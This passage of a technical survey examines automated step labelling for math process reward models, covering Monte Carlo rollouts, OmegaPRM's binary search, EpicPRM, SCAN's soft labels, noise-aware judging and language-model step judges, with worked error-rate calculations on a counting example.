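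They then ranked solutions by a score that favors both mixed labels and high success rates on the steps marked right. With one base model, training on the top tenth gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 65.1 for the full dataset. With another, the top tenth gave 64.6 and the full dataset 65.6. Requiring more successes before marking a step right lowered F1 on both models, probably because it also rejected right steps in hard problems. A low success count is a reason to doubt a label, but it doesn't show whether the step is wrong or just hard to continue from.

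### Why mined solutions may be harder to label

Rollout labels may be less accurate for hard negatives than for ordinary solutions. The reasons below are inferences from how the method works. SCAN measured label errors on ProcessBench, not on hard negatives, so its results do not establish the size of the effect.

Wrong answers come disproportionately from problems that the model finds hard. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Nine in ten of its wrong solutions come from the hard half. If the completer has the same success rates from right prefixes, eight rollouts mark 43% of right prefixes wrong on hard problems and almost none on easy ones. The false negative rate is 22% across all solutions and 39% across the wrong ones. A right prefix usually makes a problem easier to finish, so the real rates should be lower, but the rate is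 still likely to be higher across wrong solutions. This fits SCAN's finding that marks placed too early occur mostly on problems the completer rarely solves.

Using the same model to write and complete solutions, as SCAN does to save computation, makes this worse. If that model usually finds common multiples by multiplying the two divisors, it will keep making the mistake in step 5 of the counting solution when it continues from steps 1 to 4. Suppose only one rollout in ten avoids the mistake. With eight rollouts per step, the method then has an 89% chance of marking one of the four correct steps wrong before it reaches step 5. If it did reach step 5, it would label that step correctly, because the shared weakness makes recovery unlikely. A completer from an unrelated model family might avoid the repeated mistake, although a much stronger one could introduce late marks by repairing step 5.

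Selecting for high PRM scores may lead to the opposite error, where false steps are labeled correct. A PRM trained on rollout labels learns to predict whether the completer can still succeed, so it can give a false step a high score if the completer often recovers from it. Mining would collect that step as a PRM mistake, but new rollouts would probably label it correct again, and retraining would reinforce the high score. Rollouts can correct the PRM only where it has overestimated the completer's chance of recovery.

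Which effect dominates probably depends on the selection rule. Taking the highest-scoring wrong solutions from the whole pool favours problems the completer often solves, and therefore late marks. A quota for each problem brings in more hard problems and more early marks. Researchers could test this on the second phase of PRM800K, where people have already marked the first errors in solutions that a PRM selected. They could sample rollouts from those solutions, have people label randomly chosen wrong solutions to the same problems, and compare how often the method misplaces the error in each group.

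## OmegaPRM and binary search over prefixes

Math-Shepherd samples rollouts after every step, including many far from the first error. If a wrong prefix stays wrong as steps are added, a single test in the middle of a solution can show which half contains the first error. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the first error by binary search and keeps the rollouts for later searches.

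### The search

The search keeps track of the latest prefix it believes is right and the earliest it believes is wrong. At the start, these are the bare problem and the full solution with its wrong answer. The search then repeats four operations:

1. Take the prefix midway between the two.
2. Sample K rollouts from it.
3. If any rollout reaches the right answer, treat the prefix as right and look for the error after it.
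4. If none does, treat the prefix as wrong and look for the error at or before its last step.

When only one step separates the two prefixes, that step is the first error.

Suppose every test on the counting solution gives the correct result. Prefix 4 passes, so the error comes later. Prefixes 6 and 5 then fail, so the first error is step 5. With eight rollouts per test, the search uses 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for testing all eight steps. For a solution with M steps and K rollouts per test, the search takes O(K log M) rollouts instead of O(KM).

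A scan that stops at its first failure would need 40 rollouts here, so the practical saving is smaller. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the saving on 800 wrong solutions from a dataset whose solutions averaged ten steps. Sequential search tested 5.3 prefixes per solution and binary search tested 3.3, a reduction of 38%.

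OmegaPRM is designed to divide a solution into about 16 pieces, and its search stops when the remaining piece is shorter than one-sixteenth of the average solution. Because it does not use natural step boundaries, a piece can begin in the middle of a sentence. Luo and colleagues suggest that meaningful boundaries are unnecessary for training a PRM, but without them the label identifies only the stretch of text that contains the error.

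### Reusing rollouts in a tree

Each wrong rollout is a wrong solution with its own first error. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts from prefix 4 reach 33 and one does not. The failed rollout shares steps 1 to 4 with the original solution, and prefix 4 has already passed its test, so a new search only has to cover the continuation. If the continuation has four steps, two tests are enough.

Over many searches, the tested prefixes form a tree with the problem at its root. Each node stores a prefix, its rollouts and the share of those rollouts that succeed, which Luo and colleagues call MC. A branch covers one or more steps, and the single-step branches become training examples. Several branches can start from the same node, so the data can contain both right and wrong continuations of one prefix.

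The next search starts from a stored rollout whose prefix has an MC strictly between 0 and 1. The algorithm ranks the candidates by adding a bonus for rarely visited nodes to

Q = α^(1 − MC) × β^(len / L),

where len is the rollout's length in tokens, or word fragments. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500. A failed rollout of 200 tokens gets a Q of 0.88 if seven in eight rollouts from its prefix succeed, and 0.52 if only one in eight does. Extending the first rollout to 1,000 tokens lowers its Q to 0.74. The rule therefore favours fairly short wrong answers that follow promising prefixes.

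Luo and colleagues took the idea from the convincing wrong answers in PRM800K, but their rule can select different solutions. Q depends on how often the completer succeeds from the prefix and does not involve a PRM, unlike mining by PRM score. A solution that starts well and then makes a careless arithmetic slip gets a high Q, even if any PRM would catch the slip. If nine in ten continuations of prefix 4 make the false claim about 24 and fail, they get a low Q, even though a PRM that has learned the same false rule would score them highly.

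This makes Q useful for collecting data before any PRM exists, but less useful for correcting an existing PRM, because retraining the PRM does not change which rollouts Q ranks highest.

### Settings and results

Luo and colleagues started from 12,000 MATH training problems and ran up to 100 searches per problem, with eight rollouts per test. To reduce label errors, they first sampled 32 rollouts for each problem and dropped the problems where all or none succeeded. This filter removes only the extremes, since a problem that the completer solves 10% of the time still has a 97% chance of being kept.

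With the same computing budget, labelling every step produced 200,000 examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, of which Luo and colleagues used 1.5 million. Binary search over 16 pieces needs four tests instead of 16, so it can explain only about a factor of four in the 75-fold increase. Most of the rest probably comes from reusing the tree. But examples from one tree share much of their text, so 15 million of them carry less information than 15 million from separate solutions.

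The paper also compared three kinds of label by the resulting PRMs' accuracy in classifying steps from a small test set. Soft labels gave 70.1%, hard labels 63.3%, and pairwise labels, which express a preference between two next steps based on their success rates, 64.2%. The main experiments used soft labels, which reduce the effect of search errors. If two of eight rollouts recover from an error at step 5, the search wrongly moves past that step, but if the prefix becomes a training example, the PRM still trains on its value of 0.25. A pipeline that needs a marked first error would mark the wrong step.

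For the main results, Luo and colleagues used PRM scores to weight a majority vote among 64 solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Voting method | Gemini Pro | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 67.2% | 54.7% |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 67.2% | 57.4% |
| PRM trained on a rerun of Math-Shepherd's method | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 67.6% | 57.2% |
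| PRM trained on OmegaPRM data | 69.4% | 58.2% |

Most of the paper's reported gain for Gemini Pro, from 51% to 69.4%, comes from voting, because the 51% is the accuracy of a single answer. The PRM adds 2.2 points, or 11 problems out of 500. These results are from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced both models tested. The comparison with PRM800K does not isolate label quality, because PRM800K's solutions came from a different model. The rerun of Math-Shepherd's method is a closer comparison because it used solutions from Gemini, and OmegaPRM beat it by two to three points.

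### When a test gives the wrong result

Luo and colleagues describe the search "assuming no false positives or negatives", though they acknowledge that their labels contain both. A single wrong result is enough to misplace the error, because the search never returns to a part of the solution it has ruled out.

| Mistake on the counting solution | Test results | Step blamed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 passes, 6 fails, 5 fails | 5 |
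| False negative at prefix 4 | 4 fails, 2 passes, 3 passes | 4 |
| False positive at prefix 5 | 4 passes, 6 fails, 5 passes | 6 |
| False positive at prefix 6 | 4 passes, 6 passes, 7 fails | 7 |

The last row shows the result for the success counts used earlier to illustrate Math-Shepherd, so binary search marks step 7 as the first error, just as the full scan did.

The earlier calculation for a hard problem gave a false negative rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 57% with eight rollouts. To return step 5, binary search must correctly classify one right prefix and two wrong ones. The chance of this is 0.83 × 0.43², or about 15%, compared with 21% for a full scan that selects the first failing prefix.

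Which method does better depends on which kind of mistake is removed. With no false positives, binary search finds step 5 in 83% of cases and the scan in 48%. With no false negatives, binary search finds it in 19% and the scan in 43%. False negatives hurt the scan more because it has to pass every right prefix before the error. False positives hurt binary search more because it often tests several wrong prefixes, and passing any of them moves the search past the error.

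The position of the error matters too. The next table includes averages over all eight possible positions, with the same error rates.

| Method and position of the first error | Marked too early | Marked correctly | Marked too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan, step 5 | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Binary search, step 5 | 17% | 15% | 68% |
| Full scan, average position | 43% | 27% | 31% |
| Binary search, average position | 17% | 25% | 58% |

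On average, binary search is almost as accurate as the scan and uses much less compute. But when it is wrong, it usually marks a step after the first error, which is probably more damaging for best-of-N than marking a step before it.

Adding the saved rollouts to the same tests would make binary search less likely to find the error. With 21 rollouts per test, it would use about as many in total as a full scan with eight per test, but its chance of finding step 5 would drop to about 1%, because nearly every wrong prefix would have at least one lucky recovery. With three rollouts per test, the chance would be 26%.

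All these figures assume independent mistakes at different prefixes and constant error rates throughout the solution. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, since a completer that rarely recovers from step 5 may rarely recover from step 6 either. If the tests at those two prefixes always agreed, binary search's 15% would rise to 36%. The scan would also reach 36% if its tests of the four correct prefixes always agreed. The ranking of the two methods is therefore uncertain, but they are still vulnerable to different kinds of mistakes.

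### Noisy binary search

Computer scientists have studied binary search with unreliable answers for decades. *An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) uses a standard version in which each answer is wrong independently with a fixed probability below one half. The error rate of OmegaPRM's test can exceed one half, as with the false positive rate of 57%. Taking the majority result of three such tests would raise that rate to 60%.

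A model that Karp and Kleinberg proposed in 2007 fits rollouts better. Given a row of coins sorted by their unknown probability of landing heads, the task is to find where that probability crosses a target. Each prefix corresponds to a coin, and each failed rollout to a head. The search compares a prefix's failure rate with the target instead of accepting the prefix after one success. More rollouts then make the result more reliable, provided that correct and incorrect prefixes have failure rates on opposite sides of the target.

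For n coins and a tolerance of ε around the target, the required number of flips grows as log n / ε². The simplest approach is to repeat each test until its result is reliable, which adds a factor of roughly log log n. Karp and Kleinberg removed that factor, but in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms beats plain repetition only when n exceeds about 10 to the power of 10¹¹. Gretta and Price's own Bayesian method beat repetition in their experiments with 1,000 or more coins. Most solutions have fewer than 20 steps, so plain repetition is probably good enough.

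The Bayesian approach is still useful because it never rules out any part of a solution. It assigns a probability to every possible error position, tests near the median, updates the probabilities and repeats. Suppose prefix 4 passes, then prefixes 6 and 5 fail. Ordinary binary search would conclude that step 5 is the first error. But if every position was equally likely at the start, correct prefixes fail 17% of the time and wrong prefixes pass 57% of the time, step 5 has only a 23% chance of being the first error. Steps 1 to 4 have about 15% each, because wrong prefixes pass so often that a pass at prefix 4 is weak evidence. The Bayesian search would test prefix 3 next.

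Repeated tests and Bayesian updating do not correct a mistake that recurs whenever the same prefix is tested. Both methods locate a change in the completer's success rate, which may not occur at the first false step. If step 5 is the first false step, but nine in ten rollouts recover from steps 5 and 6 and none from step 7, the success rate drops at step 7, and further tests only increase confidence in that wrong location. A correct prefix from which the completer never succeeds will also fail every test. Correcting these mistakes requires a different completer or evidence other than rollouts.

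The sorting assumption also holds only approximately. Success rates can rise as a solution makes progress and then fall at the error, as they do in the counting example. On a hard problem, the rate may start below a fixed target, so the search could reject correct early steps.

### Adaptive allocation of rollouts

Sun and colleagues address this in EpicPRM with a cutoff that varies by problem. EpicPRM marks a step wrong if the success rate after it is no more than half the rate from the problem alone. Suppose six of eight rollouts from the bare counting problem succeed, which puts the cutoff at 0.375. With the earlier success counts, prefix 4 passes at 0.88, while prefixes 6 and 5 fail at 0.13 and 0.25, so the search correctly returns step 5. It would still miss an error from which half of the rollouts recover.

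To reduce the effect of chance in small samples, EpicPRM weights rollouts by log-perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the completer, instead of counting them. As published, however, the formula gives more weight to less likely rollouts, so its advantage over counting is unclear.

The framework also varies the number of rollouts by problem. It samples 16 from the bare problem and adds more until at least ten succeed, with a limit of 72 in the cost comparison. The first test comes earlier in the solution for hard problems than for easy ones, because Sun and colleagues found that errors tended to occur earlier on hard problems. But they located those errors automatically, and false negatives also produce early error labels on hard problems, so part of the pattern may come from the labelling.

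EpicPRM used 47% fewer rollouts than binary search with a fixed 48 rollouts per prefix, but tested only 3% fewer prefixes, so nearly all the reduction came from varying the number of rollouts per prefix. A small PRM trained on 50,000 labelled steps from EpicPRM had an average F1 of 35.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 26.6 for the same base model trained on Math-Shepherd data and 41.1 for PRM800K. The datasets also differ in their source solutions and balance of labels, so the search method may explain only part of the gap.

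Ma and colleagues vary the number of rollouts per prefix. They group a prefix's rollouts by length and by the completer's confidence, then sample more from the group whose success rate has the widest confidence interval. Prefixes with an estimated success rate between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven. They compare this with a fixed 16 rollouts per prefix, a number they attribute partly to Luo and colleagues, although Luo and colleagues used eight.

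This allocation would not suit a search that uses hard labels. A prefix with a success rate near 0.5 almost certainly passes after a few rollouts, so extra rollouts are wasted on it. The doubtful cases are prefixes with no successes so far. If one in five rollouts from a correct prefix succeeds, there is a 26% chance that the first six all fail.

The accuracy gains are also hard to interpret because Ma and colleagues describe building their training data from MATH500 and GSM8K problems, and then test on MATH500. On the other three benchmarks, with GLM-4-9B as the generator and best-of-four selection, their PRM was 0 to 1.1 points ahead of one trained on PRM800K.

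Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, order their tests by uncertainty instead of using binary search. They measure the uncertainty of the model's token probabilities at each step and first test the steps where it rises most. Once they find a step from which the model succeeds less often than it does from the problem alone, they mark that step and everything after it as wrong. On 1,500 solutions, 1,040 of them wrong, this took 52% fewer tests and 34% fewer rollouts than EpicPRM's search.

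Han and colleagues describe their target as the most uncertain error, not the first one. A failed test shows only that something has gone wrong by that point. If the largest increase in uncertainty came at step 7 of the counting solution, prefix 7 would fail and the method would stop there, leaving steps 5 and 6 marked as correct. The method averaged about 1.4 tests per solution, which measures how quickly it finds a failing prefix but not how accurately it locates the error.

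Even so, the two sets of labels were about equally useful for training. Han and colleagues labelled the same 40,000 examples with both methods, and the resulting PRMs had average F1 scores of 40.3 for the uncertainty method and 40.7 for EpicPRM's search. Choosing the error step at random gave 23.5, so the location of the label matters. The two methods may have scored so closely because large increases in uncertainty often occur near the first error, or because both sets of labels contain enough mistakes to hide the difference.

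That result may not hold for hard negatives. Han and colleagues selected the solutions the model was most uncertain about, but a false rule stated with confidence, such as the claim about 24, may not increase the model's uncertainty.

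## SCAN and reflection-aware labelling

Better search cannot correct a rollout test that keeps giving the same wrong result. Two groups therefore compared rollout labels with human ones and tried to correct the labels themselves. *SCAN*, from Soochow University and Tencent, adjusts each label according to how well the completer handles the problem. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, uses a language model to discard misleading rollouts, then changes labels that strongly conflict with the PRM's predictions.

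### Early and late marks

SCAN took ProcessBench's human labels as the truth and tested four completers: two general-purpose Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer produced eight rollouts from every step, and the earliest step from which no rollout succeeded became the predicted first error. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch. SCAN calls the share of those attempts that succeed the completer's self-confidence on the problem, although it measures success rather than how certain the model is.

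They counted 51.8% of labels from the larger Qwen model and 56.2% from the larger Llama model as wrong. They call a mark before the true first error under-estimation and a mark after it over-estimation. Any mark on a flawless solution also counts as under-estimation, so some of this noise would not arise in a dataset of only wrong answers.

Under-estimation occurred mainly on problems with low self-confidence. The larger Qwen model over-estimated, marking the error too late, mainly on problems it usually solves, while the larger Llama model's late marks were spread more evenly. A strong completer's rollouts keep succeeding until the solution contains more errors than the completer can repair.

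*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a repair. A solution about two perfect squares that differ by 133 wrongly factorises 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this error to a wrong answer, while a strong one finds that the resulting numbers are not integers, tries other factors and reaches the correct answer, 205.

Even so, *SCAN* found the labels most accurate on high-confidence problems. When a completer misplaced an error on these problems, it usually placed it slightly too late.

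### Calculating a SCAN label

To build a training set, the researchers sampled 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and used the share with correct answers as the model's self-confidence on that problem. They kept only problems above a confidence cutoff, which reduces the number of labels that place the first error too early. They labelled solutions with correct answers as error-free, without running rollouts. For solutions with wrong answers, the same model generated completions from each step in turn until it reached a step from which none gave the correct answer.

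SCAN then softens the labels just before the predicted error to allow for late marks. Let c be the share of rollouts that succeed after a step and SC the self-confidence. The label is

min(c / SC, 1) for the predicted error and the two steps before it,

1 for all earlier steps.

The counting solution shows the effect. Its first error is step 5, but ordinary hard labels put it at step 7. If the completer solves the bare problem 75% of the time, the labels become:

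| Step | Successful rollouts (c) | Hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Sum is 41 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Divisible by 24 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 |
| 6. Four of these | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 / 0.75 = 0.17 |
| 7. 41 − 4 = 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the PRM currently scores step 5 at 0.85. Training with the usual cross-entropy loss pushes the score towards the label in proportion to the gap between them. The hard label is 0.15 above the score, so it pushes the score up and reinforces the PRM's mistake. SCAN's label, which comes from the same rollouts, is 0.52 below the score, so it pushes the score down and corrects the mistake.

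This works only if the mark is at most two steps late. If one rollout had also recovered after step 7, the predicted error would have moved to step 8 and step 5 would have kept its label of 1. Softening also doesn't help when the mark is too early, because a correct step with no successful rollouts still gets 0.

Dividing by self-confidence makes labels from strong and weak completers more comparable. If a completer succeeds half the time both from the bare problem and from a prefix, the prefix gets a label of 1 instead of 0.5. The drawback is that division also raises the labels of false steps. If a quarter of the same completer's rollouts recover from a false step, the step gets 0.5, whereas a completer with a self-confidence of 1 and the same recovery rate would give it 0.25.

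Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to distrust "right" labels based on very few successes. In their simplified model, an ideal PRM assigns each step a probability q of being right, and the average squared size of a training update is proportional to q(1 − q). Updates are therefore largest on the steps that are hardest to judge. If noise flips each label with probability η, the expression becomes

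(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η.

When η is 0.25, q drops out, and updates are as large on obvious steps as on doubtful ones. They argue that steps marked correct on the basis of very few successes behave like flipped labels. The model assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely. This is doubtful just before a predicted error, so the model supports softening in general more than it supports SCAN's particular rule.

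### What the corrected labels achieved

*SCAN* reports an average ProcessBench F1 of 19.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when prompted to find errors, and 59.1 for the same model after training as a PRM on SCAN data. The increase includes the benefit of training a PRM at all, so other PRMs based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B provide a closer comparison.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
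|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN-Base | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| SCAN-Pro | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |

SCAN-Base contains 101,000 examples that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generated and labelled. SCAN-Pro adds about 97,000 from the larger Qwen model and the smaller Llama model. SCAN-Pro's lead over PRM800K comes entirely from the two easier subsets. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on SCAN-Pro located 44.2% of errors, against 35.7% for the one trained on PRM800K, but it accepted only 47.8% of error-free solutions, against 87.3%. Training on problems that small models usually solve may have made it too likely to find errors in difficult but sound reasoning.

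The differences were smaller in best-of-8 selection from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions. SCAN-Pro reached 70.1%, PRM800K 69.3% and Math-Shepherd 68.3%, while majority voting reached 68.7%.

The ablations give better evidence that the corrections themselves help. They started from uncorrected labels on the SCAN-Pro solutions, and softening the labels and dividing by self-confidence each improved both F1 and best-of-8 accuracy. Without these corrections, the PRM soon began to overfit the noise. Softening the labels of only two steps worked better than using all hard or all soft labels. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better than hard ones, but they did not test a mixture. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, estimating self-confidence from 128 solutions instead of 64 also helped.

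The researchers also report that denoising cut the share of wrong labels on ProcessBench from 51.8% to 29.4% for the larger Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the larger Llama completer. They do not explain how they counted labels such as 0.33, and some of the reduction presumably comes from leaving out difficult problems.

Generating and labelling SCAN-Pro took 374.5 GPU hours, or about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. The researchers put the inference compute at 6% of that needed for ordinary rollout labelling. SCAN saves computation by using small completers, stopping at the first failure and skipping rollouts for solutions with right answers. The researchers rejected tree search because its steps depend on one another, which makes it hard to run in parallel, and because storing the trees takes a lot of memory.

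Skipping solutions with right answers lets some false steps into the training set labelled as correct. An example the researchers use to check their PRM shows how this can happen. The solution finds that c = 3 satisfies c³ − 4c² + 9 = 0, but later claims that the same equation has no positive integer solutions. Its final answer is still right, and the human check marks every step correct. The PRM gave the false step 0.62, its lowest score in the solution.

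### What the confidence filter discards

Selecting problems by self-confidence could remove many of the hard negatives that the labels are meant to correct. In the earlier example of a model that solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a cutoff of 0.75 would discard nine in ten of its wrong solutions.

The share of hard negatives lost may be lower, because a PRM trained on rollout labels tends to give high scores where the completer often succeeds. Losing problems that expose shared misconceptions is more serious. If nine in ten of the model's solutions to the counting problem treat numbers divisible by 4 and 6 as multiples of 24, its self-confidence on that problem cannot exceed 0.1. The problem then never reaches labelling, even though a PRM based on that model may give high scores to steps that use the same false rule.

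*SCAN* partly answers this objection. It argues that a completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty, because one that is too weak produces uninformative labels and one that is much too strong repairs every error. On this view, most of the discarded solutions would have received bad labels anyway. That justifies not labelling them with this completer, but they still need labels from another source.

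Adding more completers did not solve the problem in the SCAN experiments. Moving from SCAN-Base to SCAN-Pro raised accuracy on flawed solutions from 67.1% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 55.6% to 58.6% on MATH, but lowered it from 44.9% to 44.2% on OlympiadBench and from 41.6% to 37.8% on Omni-MATH. However, the added completers were small, and each labelled only its own solutions. Nobody tested whether a stronger completer could label the solutions that the filter rejected.

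A check of 60 ProcessBench samples also fits the objection. The SCAN PRM handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly, compared with 10 of 20 conceptual errors and 9 of 20 logical ones. These samples are small, and conceptual errors may be harder for any PRM, so the result does not establish that the filter caused the difference.

Keeping only the labels on which two completers agree involves a similar trade-off. In the *Athena* experiment, Wang and colleagues labelled steps from 50 PRM800K problems with a weak completer and a strong one. The labels were 78.2% and 83.4% accurate respectively, and 94.1% accurate where the two agreed. If the completers' errors were independent, they would agree on about 69% of steps and be right on 95% of those, close to the measured 94.1%. The discarded steps would include false ones that only the strong completer can repair, such as the factorisation of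 133. These may be the steps in a mined solution where a label is most needed.

### Rollouts that succeed by revising a step

The noise-aware study keeps difficult problems and examines how each rollout succeeds. It first measured the accuracy of ordinary hard labels on human-labelled steps from the PRM800K test set, using rollouts from seven Qwen models. It then measured the accuracy again after a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had removed misleading successes.

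| Rollout generator | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, judged | F1, plain | F1, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.682 | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.678 | 0.551 | 0.687 |
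| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.667 | 0.549 | 0.680 |

Plain labels were correct 61% to 67% of the time, and using a larger generator did not reliably improve them. These figures are well below those in *Athena*, although both studies used PRM800K. Different proportions of wrong steps in the samples may explain part of the gap, because rollout labels are often more accurate on correct steps than on wrong ones and so look more accurate overall when few steps are wrong.

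The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step under test and one successful rollout to remove misleading successes. If the rollout reached the right answer by correcting a flaw in the step under test, it counts as a failure for that step.

In the counting solution, two of the eight rollouts from step 5 recover. If both explicitly replace the false claim about 24 with the correct one about 12, the judge should discard them, and step 5 gets a "wrong" label. A rollout that lists the common multiples without mentioning the earlier claim is harder to recognise as a correction. The judge must also catch every recovery, since one remaining success makes the step "right". If it has an independent 80% chance of catching each one, it fixes the label 64% of the time with two recoveries and 33% of the time with five.

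The judge can also reject a sound rollout. This does little harm when seven rollouts have succeeded, but it changes the label when only one has, as often happens on hard problems. The results in the table suggest that the method is not the high-precision filter that *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes. If F1 is the usual score for detecting wrong steps, we can calculate from accuracy and F1 how many labels changed in each direction. Of all the steps tested for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, about 7% were wrong steps that the judge newly caught, and about 4% were right steps that it newly rejected.

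Judging also takes a lot of compute. The training set has about a million steps with eight rollouts each, so judging them could require several million calls to the judge.

### Labels the PRM disputes

Discarding successes cannot rescue a correct step from which every rollout fails. The researchers address those errors with noise-aware iterative training, in which the PRM revises its own training labels:

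1. Train a PRM on the judged labels.
2. Use it to score every training step.
3. If the score differs from the label by more than a threshold δ, replace the label with the score. Otherwise, keep the label.
4. Retrain on the revised labels and repeat.

They revised the labels in three rounds, with δ set to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. If every rollout from step 3 of the counting solution had failed, that step would start with a label of 0. A PRM score of 0.9 would then change the label to 0.9, largely undoing the false negative.

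The researchers trained PRMs on the labels from each stage, using 128,000 solutions. The best-of-8 figures below are averages over four test sets, with solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hard labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After the judge | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After the PRM's revisions | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The two accuracies behind each F1 score imply an average of about 47 for the middle row, so the judge's contribution may be slightly larger than reported. The final best-of-8 result barely exceeds majority voting, at 75.8%. The paper also lists MATH-500, normally a test set, as a source of training problems, which makes the MATH part of the best-of-8 result less reliable.

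### Whether self-correction entrenches mistakes

The revision rule is especially risky for hard negatives. Suppose the judge correctly labels step 5 as 0, but the PRM scores it at 0.85. The difference exceeds δ, so the rule replaces the correct label with 0.85. If the judge had missed the error and left the label at 1, the rule would keep that label in the first two rounds and lower it only to 0.85 in the third. In either case, the PRM would continue to train on the high score that made the solution a hard negative.

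*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* defends the rule by arguing that little noise remains after judging, so a strong disagreement is more likely to reveal a bad label than a PRM error. But in its own measurements, about 30% of judged labels were still wrong. The inference is also doubtful, because which error is more likely depends on whether the PRM is more accurate than the labels. If labels are right 69% of the time and the PRM 80%, with independent errors, the PRM is right in 64% of disagreements. If the PRM is right only 60% of the time, this share falls to 40%.

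A PRM can become more accurate than its labels when their errors are random, because mistakes on similar steps partly cancel out. The rule is therefore reasonable on ordinary data. But miners choose hard negatives because the PRM has overrated them, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on these examples. The best defence of the rule is that the PRM has just trained on the judged labels, so its score for step 5 should already have fallen. Whether it has fallen far enough depends partly on how many other examples still treat the false rule as correct.

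Revising the labels raised the seven-billion-parameter PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions in all four ProcessBench subsets, including from 22.5% to 35.8% on OlympiadBench. With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, average F1 rose from 32.4 to 39.0, but F1 on OlympiadBench fell from 22.8 to 21.4, perhaps because a weaker PRM is less able to correct labels on hard problems. These results do not show general entrenchment. The researchers do not report a comparison with equally long training on unchanged labels, so some of the gain could come from the extra training, although *SCAN* found that repeated passes over automatic labels quickly caused overfitting.

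One of their examples closely resembles a hard negative. A solution treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain labels scored this step at 0.89, the one trained on judged labels at 0.43 and the final one at 0.36. Most of the improvement came from the judge's labels, and the PRM's own revisions did not reverse it. But if this step had been in the training set with its correct label of 0, the first round of revision would have replaced that label with the PRM's score of 0.43.

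## Language models as step judges

A judge is a language model prompted to read a solution and identify the wrong steps. It examines each step directly instead of testing whether a completer can recover from it. The noise-aware study used a judge only to screen successful rollouts, but a judge can also label a whole solution without any rollouts.

### The prompt and the vote

Zheng and colleagues tested judges on ProcessBench with a simple procedure:

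1. Number the steps and enclose each in tags.
2. Give the judge the problem and the numbered steps, and ask for a critique of each step in order.
3. Ask for the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none, in a format that a program can read.
4. Repeat this several times and take the most common index.

Writing a critique lets the judge check a step before answering, but a critique can look thorough and still miss the error. Suppose a judge checking the counting solution divides 100 by 4 and by 6, confirms the counts of 25 and 16, and adds them to get 41. At step 5, it only rewords the solution's false rule, writing that a number divisible by both 4 and 6 must be divisible by their product, 24, and accepts the claim. It then lists 24, 48, 72 and 96, repeats the subtraction and returns −1.

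Trying 12 as an example would have exposed the mistake. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, caught a similar error this way in a ProcessBench solution that claimed cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The model tried θ = 30°, found that the two cosines have opposite signs, and correctly identified the step with the error.

Voting helps if the judge usually makes such a check. If 60% of its critiques name step 5 and the rest return −1, a vote over eight critiques names step 5 about 71% of the time, with ties broken at random. That falls to about 29% if only 40% of the critiques name step 5.

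Both effects appear in the ProcessBench results. Zheng and colleagues compared an eight-sample vote with a single answer from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Voting raised the average F1 of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open model, from 58.5 to 61.2. The score of QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 49.1 to 71.5, though some of that gain may come from abandoning greedy decoding, which can make a model repeat itself during long reasoning. The score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 14.1 to 5.1 because the model already reported errors in most flawless solutions, and voting made these false reports more consistent.

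### Supplying the answer or a reference solution

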